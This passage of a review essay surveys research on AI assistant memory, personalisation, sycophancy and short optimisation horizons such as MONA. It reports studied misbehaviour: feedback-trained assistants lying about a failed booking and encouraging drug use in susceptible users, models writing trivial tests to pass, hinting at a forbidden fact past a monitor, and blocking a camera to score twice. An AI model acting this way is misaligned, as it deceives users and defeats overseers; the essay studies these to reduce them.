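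Users of a companion like Luke would therefore probably notice little loss if a rule allowed it to keep only a short summary. But satisfaction may be the wrong measure for some facts. An allergy might matter in one conversation out of a hundred, so remembering it would hardly change the average rating even if it prevented a trip to hospital. None of these experiments measures the value of remembering such facts. Critics of long-term modelling also have least reason to oppose this kind of memory, because a user can state an allergy in a few words and check that the assistant has it right.

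### Inferred preferences

Zhang and colleagues also compared replies with and without a profile. They gave five models a request together with traits that human annotators had judged relevant to it, and had each model write a personalised reply. Three annotators compared these with generic replies and rated 54.6% of the personalised ones no better. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained slightly from the traits on average, while Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 got worse.

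People had already picked out the relevant traits for the models, an advantage the models wouldn't have in use. When models chose the traits themselves, they marked 40–60% as relevant, while the annotators marked about 20%. The annotators didn't know the users, so they could tell whether a reply looked better, but not whether it suited the person who had asked. Tests of over-personalisation examine the harm that irrelevant traits can do.

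The benefit is much larger in programming. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) paired a coding agent with a second model that reads a developer's past sessions and keeps a profile of their habits, such as how they like code tested and how many questions they will tolerate. GPT-5 simulated the developers in a test of 500 vaguely worded tasks. The agent solved 18.1% of the tasks alone and 59.7% with the second model. Letting the agent search the raw sessions helped much less, and with an older model it lowered the success rate from 18.7% to 14.4%.

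Not all of this gain comes from knowing the developer over time. On a different set of ambiguous tasks, with no past sessions to learn from, the second model still raised the success rate from 51.9% to 63.4%. The simulation also put agents that didn't know a developer's habits at a large disadvantage. Some simulated developers would answer only one question and might refuse to say more if the agent asked several at once, so an agent that knew this in advance could get the information it needed. Real developers can be terse too, but few would refuse to answer a second question if the project would fail without it.

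Zhou and colleagues then gave the system to 17 professional developers for three weeks. The developers accepted 86% of its 174 suggestions, in full or with changes. The study had no control group, so this doesn't show that the system improved their work. Most suggestions were modest, such as adding tests for a new function or keeping edits small. One developer said the system helped them write out "rules I already have," which suggests that part of the benefit came from repeating what they had already told it.

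On present evidence, banning inferred preferences would therefore make a general chatbot only slightly less useful, and a coding agent perhaps much less useful. Even for the coding agent, the useful inferences are about how someone likes to work, and they don't require predicting what that person will want on reflection.

### Long-term goals

Only one of the experiments that compare two versions of a system has the system plan well beyond its next action and then checks the result months later. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. All the students had the same lessons and AI tutor. For half, chosen at random, software also picked the practice problems. It kept a running estimate of each student's starting level, speed of learning and likely ceiling, based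 partly on their chats with the tutor and their edits to their code. Before setting a problem, it simulated many possible sequences and chose the first problem from the one it predicted would leave the student performing best. The other students worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI. That would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, and students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The adaptive group completed about as many problems as the other students but spent longer on them.

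This is good evidence that a system can help people by modelling them and looking ahead. The tutor also couldn't raise exam scores just by making students feel satisfied. But the software modelled what students *knew*, and the course supplied the goal. It never had to work out whether a student wanted to learn Python, or would still want to in a year. Of the four designs, it is closest to a long-term model that works on instruction, and a limit on guessing people's goals wouldn't affect it.

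The closest evidence on goals comes from tests of patience. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Two reasoning models chose the later reward when the prompt favoured the future, but only partly adjusted their choices to the identity or location of the person they were choosing for. The study didn't test whether a model can predict a particular user's goals.

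None of these experiments shows that an assistant serves a user better by predicting what she will want next year than by asking her. The survey data behind HorizonBench would allow a modest first test. Participants predicted their own ratings up to 12 weeks ahead, so researchers could check whether a model given their histories would have predicted those ratings more accurately. If not, there would be little reason to let the model act on its predictions.

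### Handing over a project for months

Asking the user is less effective when the assistant works for days at a time. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how people prepare for this. The researchers asked 16 professionals at their own institution, all experienced with AI agents, to describe a months-long project, once for a human colleague and once for an AI.

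Participants' instructions for the AI averaged 346 words, about twice the 175 they wrote for colleagues. They gave colleagues a goal and some open questions, but gave the AI templates, approved sources and rules about when to stop and report. One told it to check in at least once a day. Another worried that if he just asked for a database, the AI would choose a sophisticated one that was a nightmare to maintain, whereas a colleague would guess that he wanted something simple. One participant compared the delay to steering a Mars rover, where a wrong command takes 18 minutes to arrive.

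They didn't want to keep writing such instructions. Their ideal AI would understand the purpose of a project, remember it over months, and object to bad assumptions, while leaving them in the "driver's seat". Several admitted that people often don't know what they want at the start of a project. They hoped the AI would help them find out, and one imagined it stopping to ask what he really wanted.

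This requires long memory and a lot of inference, but more about the project than the person. Here, a strict rule against storing or inferring anything between sessions would burden users, who would have to anticipate every ambiguity themselves. But a rule against acting on predictions of their distant goals would remove little that they asked for.

In the interviews, participants described what they expected of AI, but nobody carried out the projects. They had models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 in mind, and may be willing to give newer agents looser instructions. Petridis and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that an agent could produce a rough draft before starting the full job, try a miniature version from start to finish, and agree with the user in advance on when to check in. A draft would give users something concrete to react to, so the agent could learn what they want from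 this project without a detailed profile of them.

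## Experiments on sycophancy, manipulation and shorter optimisation horizons

Knowing a user well may also make it easier for an assistant to tell them what they want to hear. Researchers call this sycophancy, where a model agrees with or validates a user when it should correct them or qualify what they say. Three recent studies tested whether information about users makes sycophancy worse. They mostly compared the same model's answers with and without that information, so its training, including its optimisation horizon, did not vary.

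### Advice after two weeks of chats

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. The chatbot ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and kept each student's messages in one long conversation. Students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, with and without a student's history. They adapted the dilemmas from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

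The history came either as the full chats or as a memory profile that a model had distilled from them.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with the student's chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
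| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. This may be partly because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply and the conversations didn't. Jain and colleagues suspect the instruction matters more than the information. Two other results are consistent with this. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference, and padding the input with conversations that contained nothing about the student raised the rate by 5 to 15 points in three of the models.

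GPT 5.1, the newest model tested, shows that the rise isn't inevitable, although it still mentioned no fault in 41% of its replies without a history. The Llama result is less reliable than the others because the model answered with gibberish when given some of the histories, and the researchers had to leave out 38% of them.

In a second test, on politics, two of the models explained a possible government policy on each of ten topics, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Adding the chats made no significant difference by itself. But when a model could describe a student's politics very accurately, its explanations matched that student's views more closely than when it couldn't infer the student's politics, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

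The chats were in the input either way, so the slant depended on what the model inferred from them. A rule against inferring political views might therefore reduce it, but would probably do little about the excessive agreement in personal advice, which didn't depend on understanding the user.

### Telling warranted agreement from flattery

Jain and colleagues could count every fully supportive reply as a failure because they had chosen dilemmas in which the forum had judged the user to be at fault. But users are often right, and a measure that penalises all agreement would reward a model for being contrary. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement.

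Each test message contains a claim labelled by how well it stands up, for example as false, disputed among experts, or about a private experience that nobody can check. A grading model then sorts the reply into one of seven types, from strong challenge to explicit validation, and marks it as a failure if it doesn't challenge a claim that needs correcting. Agreeing with a sound claim does not count as a failure. The grader matched the majority of human labellers on 275 of 299 examples.

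The researchers generated 3,298 messages, each designed to draw agreement on behalf of a particular invented person through flattery, hostility, an appeal to authority or some similar tactic. They ran them on 14 models, and varied what came before the message:

| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the person | +6.97 points |
| The profile, then a long conversation with the same person | +3.53 points |
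| The profile, then an equally long run of maths, science and coding questions | +2.42 points |
| A long personal conversation and no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| The maths, science and coding questions alone | −1.45 points |

All 14 models inappropriately agreed more often when the profile came directly before the message. The rise ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile had little effect, so adding profile-like text doesn't explain the increase. The results for personal conversations are harder to interpret because these conversations raised the rate of inappropriate agreement even when they came from a different person.

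The profile's effect shrank when 32,000 tokens of other text separated it from the message, which suggests that developers could reduce the problem by changing where they put the profile. But a longer context doesn't reliably reduce sycophancy. Technical questions slightly lowered inappropriate agreement in this study, while unrelated chats raised sycophancy for some models in Jain and colleagues' study. The two studies used different models and measures, so the effect of irrelevant text remains unclear.

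Models wrongly agreed most often with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Even without a profile, they did so 34.2% of the time, compared with 14.0% for users who seemed open to it. Adding a profile raised the rate of wrong agreement by 6.99 points when the stakes were high and 6.94 when they were medium, so higher stakes didn't reduce the profile's effect. If the same holds for Alice's assistant, her profile would increase wrong agreement about her blood pressure as much as about a less serious matter.

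Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe this as a stress test. The people in it are invented and every matching profile is clear and accurate, whereas a real assistant's memory is patchy. The 7-point rise is good evidence that models are sensitive to profiles, but it doesn't measure how often a profile leads to bad advice for real people.

### Memory that gets in the way

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for sycophancy and two other ways an assistant can misuse what it remembers about a user. It groups these under the term over-personalisation and tests for them with 1,700 questions about 20 users. Some questions have nothing to do with the user. For example, a keen cook asks about the difference between two internet protocols, and the model loses marks if it brings up cooking. Others invite sycophancy by having the user say something false, seek support in a moral dispute,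 or refer to a shared memory that doesn't exist. The rest test for repetition by asking different questions about the same interest. The score is one minus the average similarity between the model's replies, so a model that keeps returning to the same few facts scores badly.

The test covered six models, with four memory systems and with no memory. Adding memory lowered overall scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. Part of this drop is built into the test, because a model without memory has no record that the user cooks and so can't mention it where it's irrelevant. The questions with false facts make a fairer comparison. When memory was added, GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting the false facts fell from 81 out of 100 to between 38 and 44, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89 to between 56 and 62.

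Systems that summarise a user or build up a persona generally did more damage than a plain search of old messages. GPT-4o-mini scored 78 on the questions unrelated to the user when it used a search, and 38 when it used one of the persona-building systems. This resembles Jain and colleagues' finding that distilled profiles did more harm than raw chats in most models. But one of these systems was much better than a search at recalling facts (78 against 49 on a separate memory test), so a company that replaced it with a search would lose some of that recall.

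Hu and colleagues traced the problem to two causes. The memory systems retrieved old material even when none of it was relevant, and the models then gave that material more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. They tested five fixes, such as having the model check each memory for relevance first. The most effective fixes improved scores by up to 20% but could lower memory test scores by up to 8.5%. Milder fixes preserved recall but improved scores by at most 6.7%.

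A better approach may be to leave the profile out when the right answer doesn't depend on who is asking. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest something similar for tasks that call for correction. Alice's assistant needs the January rule when she orders dinner, but not when she asks whether a claim about salt is true. This would limit only the use of stored information, so she would keep the benefits of having it stored. However, the assistant would have to tell the two kinds of question apart, which the systems in OP-Bench did badly.

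### What raters and AI judges reward

Information about a user makes flattery easier to tailor, but training determines whether an assistant is rewarded for it. Denton and colleagues blame much of the harm from assistants on ratings that people give in the moment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked what such ratings reward, using three datasets in which people had chosen between replies.

The preferred replies were only slightly more agreeable than the rejected ones. In the dataset with the strongest pattern, the preferred reply was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 percentage points in the second dataset and 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

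The exceptions depended on who was rating. When a user made an unsound moral or interpersonal claim, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more validating reply by 23.4 points, while annotators for a dataset meant to capture diverse values disfavoured it by 2.3 points. This weakens the simple explanation that human ratings teach models to flatter, and it suggests that companies could reduce flattery by changing whom they ask for ratings and how they ask.

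Companies also train models with AI judges, which grade replies against a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 attractive-sounding values that seemed likely to go wrong, including supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a rubric for each. Their prompt didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that avoided contentious corrections when the user had the facts wrong.

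The researchers then trained a small Llama model on each rubric, and on a second rubric that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original rubrics and 36.9% with the opposite ones, and all 20 pairs differed in the same direction. This 3-point gap is small, but it had grown from 0.3 points at step 10. Twenty values picked at random showed no consistent direction, so the risk comes from particular rubrics rather than from grading by values in general.

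### Training on users' reactions

A more direct method is to train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using a language model to simulate users and their reactions to the assistant's replies. They trained the assistant on the best- and worst-received conversations, ran the new version with more simulated users, and repeated the cycle. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly every case.

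Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. The assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. In another, users described a temptation such as drug use and rewarded encouragement, so the assistant learned to give it.

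Not every user would reward an assistant for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible and had the rest give sensible feedback. The assistant learned to encourage drug use among the susceptible users while behaving properly with everyone else. It recognised the susceptible users from background information in the conversation, even when that information didn't describe them as gullible.

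A little arithmetic explains why this requires information about the user. Suppose, for illustration, that an encouraging reply earns +1 from a susceptible user and −1 from anyone else. An assistant that can't tell them apart expects

0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.96

and learns not to encourage anybody. One that can tell them apart collects the +1 and avoids the penalty. A limit on stored profiles would therefore make this kind of targeting harder, though a user's own wording may still give them away. It would do nothing about the failed booking. No user can see that failure, so the assistant can lie to all of them without knowing anything about them.

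Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage, with mixed results:

- They mixed ordinary safety data into the training. Even when it made up three-quarters of the data, it barely reduced the harm in the therapy-like setting. It did improve the model's scores on standard sycophancy and toxicity tests, so the model looked safer than it was.
- They had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting this stopped the lying, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

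When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Either way, training can produce such justifications along with harmful replies, so it is hard to judge an assistant's concern for people's long-term interests by its explanations.

All this happened in conversations of one or two exchanges. A system can have an incentive to influence users even over a short horizon, as the clickbait example in Carroll and colleagues' formal work also showed. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but that training was unstable, so the result is weak evidence about what a better method would do.

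The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. Simulated users provide much better evidence about a model's tendency to manipulate than about its success in changing what real people believe and do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures the two separately, in experiments on health, finance and public policy with people in the United States, Britain and India.

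Training on feedback from real users can also go wrong without leading to manipulation. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to get more "love" reactions. Users mostly give these as they finish a conversation, so the model began saying "bye!" more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In some conversations, the most heavily trained version said goodbye turn after turn. The model had learned to get the reaction without giving the help that would normally earn it.

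*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several kinds of user behaviour over several time spans, instead of a single reaction. Developers can then see which behaviour a model is gaming and penalise the model for it. But rewarding replies for what users do later also lengthens the optimisation horizon, so the model could learn slower kinds of influence that training on a single reaction would not reward.

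### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, tested the opposite change in *MONA* ("myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval"). They shortened the horizon in training while keeping some foresight in the reward, aiming to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward through an undesirable plan that needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone.

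In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for everything that follows it. The agent learns to maximise

r_t + γr_t+1 + γ²r_t+2 + …

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is the discount on later rewards. MONA works differently:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or a model standing in for one, estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing how it turns out.
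3. The training adds this approval, A_t, to any immediate reward, and the agent learns to maximise only r_t + A_t.
4. The next action gets its own score, and none of that score counts towards the earlier one.

The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps look worthwhile to the overseer. If it finds a trick that would increase its reward at step five, it gets no extra reward for setting the trick up at step one unless the overseer approves of that step for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues present this method as a way to make Christiano's approval-directed agents concrete enough to test.

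The MONA experiments used three environments. In the first, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and part of its reward came from passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, such as a set in which every answer was the same, and its programs did badly on independent tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs, even though both methods used the same rewards for each step.

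The second environment involved loan applications. The model had to summarise each application without mentioning a particular fact about the applicant, and then decide on the application from the summary alone. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at the fact through its choice of words, which a monitor didn't catch. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and scored about as well as is possible without the fact.

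The third was a small grid on which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, so an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. This world was simple enough for the researchers to vary the horizon. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent did the job as intended, but with a long enough horizon it learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the job at all. It still worked without cheating over a range of horizons, but a developer would have to find that range.

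### What the shorter horizon costs

An agent trained with MONA doesn't learn harmful strategies that its overseer can't understand, but it also misses excellent ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that top players at first took for a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. They meant MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They didn't recommend it for the systems of 2025, because developers could still usually detect and correct reward hacking.

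The method also depends on keeping approval separate from results. In one version of the loan test, the researchers based approval on the outcome when a fixed copy of a model completed the task. The hidden hints came back because hints that influenced the fixed model now earned approval. Similarly, if a company trained an assistant one reply at a time but based approval on whether users later renewed their subscriptions, it would bring back much of the long horizon it had meant to remove.

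*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested a more realistic overseer in the grid world. The original experiments had included a perfect overseer, calculated from the intended behaviour. In the released data, the agent trained with that overseer never blocked the camera and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time, while under ordinary training it cheated 91.5% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with simple models that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples. In the best run with these models, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the job as intended only 11.9% of the time.

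That is weak evidence either way, because Heath's training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals and he ran most of them only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything also has few chances to cheat. Longer training might make it competent or bring the cheating back.

### Two limits for two problems

A one-step horizon would remove an assistant's reason to accept a worse score today to make Alice easier to please in the autumn, which was the trade in Bob's case. But if Alice enjoys being soothed tonight, soothing her still improves the assistant's score immediately. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't fix sycophancy within a single reply. Their agent also still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer.

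An overseer with enough foresight could give the soothing reply a lower score. The overseer, rather than the assistant, would then have to predict how months of such replies would affect Alice. It would need a file on her only if the harm depended on something particular to her.

The stored profile and the horizon can therefore each cause trouble without the other:

| | Little information about Alice | A detailed profile of Alice |
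|---|---|---|
| **One-step horizon** | The assistant can flatter her on the strength of her latest message, or lie about things no user can see | It can also fit the flattery to her, and treat her differently if she seems susceptible |
| **Long horizon** | It can learn habits that keep most people coming back over months | It can work gradually on whatever she in particular finds hard to resist |

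Deleting her profile would help with the right-hand column, and shortening the horizon would help with the bottom row. Neither would help with the top-left cell, where Williams and colleagues' booking assistant belongs. That problem needs better feedback, for instance from raters who can see whether the booking succeeded.

These experiments provide the least evidence about what worries critics most, the combination of a detailed profile and a long horizon. Williams and colleagues' ten-step training was too unstable to be informative, and none of MONA's three environments contains a user whose wants can change. Heath therefore suggests content recommendation as a future test, since a recommender can gradually shift people's preferences. He expects the short horizon to suit that problem well, and he expects the hard part will be building an overseer that approves of what is good for users instead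 of what keeps them watching.

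## What audits of deployed assistants have found

Most of the experiments on memory and sycophancy used invented users or prepared questions. To learn what an assistant stores about real people, researchers have asked users to donate their records. The GDPR, the European data protection law, entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. For ChatGPT users, that copy includes their conversations and the notes the system saved during them.

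### What ChatGPT wrote down

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an ACM Web Conference paper, analysed the archives of 80 users, mostly in the United States and Europe. The archives came from a collection donated by 300 people and described in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026). All 80 users had held at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days of active use, so they were fairly committed users.

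The archives contained 2,050 memories, belonging to 65 of the 80 people. Dash and colleagues searched the message that preceded each memory for words such as "remember", "store" or "forget", and found them in only 84 cases. ChatGPT had created the other 96% unprompted. OpenAI's documentation allowed this, and users may not have minded, since someone who mentions being vegetarian may well want the assistant to remember it. But only 25 of the 65 people ever asked for a memory update, so ChatGPT chose everything that went into the other 40 people's profiles.

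About 28% of the memories contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7% contained data from the specially protected categories, which include health and religion. ChatGPT had saved health information about 35% of participants, although OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive details proactively. These percentages are rough because GPT-4o classified the memories and agreed with human annotators on the legal categories only 74% of the time on average.

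Dash and colleagues also found psychological details in 52% of the memories. One entry records that the user fears failure, especially when making big career decisions. Most entries were less personal. Of the psychological ones, 73% recorded a desire, a category that covers any preference or goal, and only 14% recorded an emotion. The old system was therefore already collecting information that could be used to build a long-term model of what people want.

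Dash and colleagues report that 84% of ChatGPT's memories were directly grounded in what users had said. But they measured grounding by how many of a memory's words also appeared in the user's history, which included ChatGPT's earlier memories, so an old mistake could count as support for a new one. When they compared memories only with what the user had written in the same conversation, the overlap fell to 63%.

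Their other test is more informative. GPT-4o judged that users had stated 77% of the memories outright or in other words, and that another 14% followed logically from what they said. It found weak support for 5% and none for 4%, though it couldn't see uploaded files. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That is probably true, but the user could have been looking for a gift for someone else. These profiles mostly stored what users had said, so a rule against inferring anything would have left about three-quarters of the entries in place.

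Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found nearly the same share of unprompted entries, 95%, among 7,051 memories from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They argue that memory turns passing complaints into lasting traits, citing examples such as a note that a user has a persistent dry cough. This clearly happens, but their numbers don't show that memory concentrates the most sensitive material. Symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but 4.3% of those in memories, and the share of items with a high privacy risk was about 3.6% in both. Their figure of 41% for memories containing health information also looks too high, because most of those entries recorded things like age, gender or occupation, and the model that classified them rated 82% of all memories as posing no privacy risk.

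Both audits describe the notes that ChatGPT kept before OpenAI changed its memory system in June 2026. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that the new system writes a prose profile with headings such as work, hobbies and travel. The share of material saved without a user's request is presumably higher now, since the new system doesn't wait for one. The audits' other percentages can't be assumed to hold for the new system.

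### Notes that were stale, misapplied or about someone else

OpenAI has tested how well ChatGPT's memory keeps up with the passage of time. According to The Decoder, its score rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% with the new system. OpenAI chose the test cases, so performance in everyday use could be better or worse.

Chatbots can also misjudge what users want when the stored facts are accurate. Brian Del Rosario, whose chatbot kept bringing up his divorce, had in fact separated from his wife and did want to lose weight. But when he asked for restaurants while he was out of town, it reminded him of a diet he had no intention of keeping on holiday. Hindustan Times also describes Mike Taylor, a consultant in New Jersey who had once mentioned being a British expat. His chatbot recommended a bar for a "proper pint", although he had moved to America partly for its dive bars. Taylor has since turned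 memory off. Del Rosario still values the feature, for instance when it remembers that his children need car seats, but he now uses separate chatbots for different parts of his life.

Profiles can also pick up facts about other people. The same article warns that a parent who asks about a child's ADHD symptoms may later get productivity advice meant for someone with attention difficulties, and that one person's job search may appear in answers to someone else on a shared account. It presents both as possibilities and names no one affected. Dash and colleagues' data appear to contain a real instance, in which a user asked ChatGPT to give someone, probably a fictional character, a more interesting job than travel writer, and ChatGPT saved the new job to memory as a fact.

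Memory has also helped people, sometimes by using the kind of information that critics would exclude. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) reports that a nurse suggested four vaccinations to a woman before a trip. ChatGPT suggested a fifth, based on lab results the woman had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed.

All of these people could tell that the assistant was using its memory. Joshua Joseph, an AI scientist at Harvard, worries more about cases where users can't tell. For example, someone might mention being short of money, ask for career advice weeks later, and be steered towards better-paid jobs without knowing why. Users don't complain about a slant they don't notice, so it is bound to be missing from press reports.

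### Handing decisions to an assistant

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a more serious problem in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were then at Anthropic. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another graded the rest on whether they could give the user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over decisions and actions that depend on the user's values.

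Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 a day with a severe risk of false beliefs. When moderate cases are included, at least one of the three risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software.

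Some users had come to depend on Claude for nearly everything. They asked it whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching their message limit. Others had it write messages to partners, former partners or relatives, sent them, and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The graders found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations. The true rate is probably higher, because this figure counts only people who said so in the same conversation.

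In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. This is the best field evidence for Denton and colleagues' claim that ratings in the moment are a poor guide to what serves people later. It isn't conclusive, since some people may want to defer to someone even after thinking about it. Risky conversations also became more common in the rated set between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know whether the models, the users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed.

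These findings don't show that memory caused the harm. To protect privacy, the study examined one transcript at a time, so there is no way to tell from it what Claude had stored about a user, or whether that user had been just as dependent six months earlier. Longer records wouldn't establish the cause either. People who depend on an assistant talk to it more, which gives it more to remember, so they would tend to have detailed profiles even if the profiles had no effect on them. People in a crisis may also confide more and decide less for themselves.

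Separating these explanations would take an experiment that randomly assigns people to have memory on or off and follows them for months. The four-month diary-companion experiment came close, but it varied memory from one session to the next and measured satisfaction, so it couldn't have detected dependence that builds slowly. The optimisation horizon is even harder to study from outside, because a transcript in which Claude soothes somebody looks the same whether training rewarded that one reply or the user's return next month.

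### How people feel about being remembered

*REMORA* (2026), which proposes a spoken memory assistant to help people live independently, reports a survey in which 92% of participants were concerned about a system keeping their conversation history. Yet 64% would accept an assistant that listened with their consent, so at least 56% held both views. *REMORA* concludes that people accept such a system in return for control over it. This is plausible, but the survey only covers what participants said they would accept, not their actual use of such a system.

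Interviews show that users differ widely in what they want from an assistant's memory. Among the disabled users in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), one didn't want the assistant to remember them at all, while another said they might reveal more if they had more control. Five wanted a visible record of what the assistant stores and where the information in an answer comes from. One said they didn't really notice when it saved anything. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Li, 2025) likewise found that many of its 18 users had an incomplete idea of how memory works, so any comfort they express with it is weak evidence in its favor.

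In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked 146 American users about times they had wanted an AI to forget something, and collected 179 incidents. They recruited only people who had felt this way, so the study can't be used to estimate how common the wish is. It is more useful for learning what people want forgotten, which includes loneliness, shame and a low opinion of oneself as well as more obvious subjects such as health and money. People may also want only some facts about a subject forgotten. For example, a user may be happy for an assistant to know that they work in tech, but not that they are looking for another job while still employed.

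Some of these people had to give personal details to get useful advice about a relationship or a legal problem, and others had typed more than they meant to while upset, drunk or short of sleep, so telling them to disclose less would not have helped much. Many wanted the assistant to use the information for the task and then not keep it.

### Whether the controls work, and who uses them

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested the controls for viewing and deleting a stored profile on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. They set up accounts for two invented people and gave each assistant personal details with unusual values, so that it couldn't later guess the right answers. They then questioned each assistant with memory on, with memory partly on, and after deleting everything.

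On average, the memory visible to users contained about 20% less than the assistants had stored. Deleting everything greatly reduced what the assistants revealed, but all five still revealed something, including details about health and self-harm. The tests used only two invented people, so they show that information can remain after a user deletes it, but not how often this happens to real users.

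Jarin and colleagues also found that users can add to their stored profiles by accident. When users pasted in text containing a phrase like "remember this", Copilot stored 25% more personal details and Claude 15% more. In another test, Gemini wrote emails on the user's behalf and leaked stored details to the recipients at a rate of 31.9%. Memory settings cannot undo such a leak once the email is sent.

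Deleting the January rule might therefore not remove it. If the assistant still hesitated over Alice's burger, she couldn't easily tell whether it had kept the rule, found it again in an old chat, or guessed from her latest message that she was on a diet.

There is much less evidence on whether people use the controls. Hindustan Times says that many users don't know about them or never check. Some of Xu and colleagues' participants couldn't find the right setting, and some did nothing because they assumed it was too late. Others deleted information repeatedly but still doubted it was "truly gone". None of these studies measures how many ordinary users ever open the memory page, a figure the companies could easily publish.

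Better memory controls might help. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes memory sources, a feature that shows what ChatGPT used to personalise an answer and lets users edit or delete it. This at least partly addresses Joseph's worry about hidden steering, provided users check it. Xu and colleagues built a system that requires less effort from users. They choose in advance from 15 kinds of information, and the software keeps any conversation that touches on those kinds out of memory, though the assistant can still use the details during that conversation. Fifteen people who tried it for about an hour found it more usable and trustworthy than cleaning up memories afterwards. All of them had already wanted an AI to forget something, so the rest of the public may care less, but a rule that works by default also protects people who never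 think about it.

### When a profile gets a new owner

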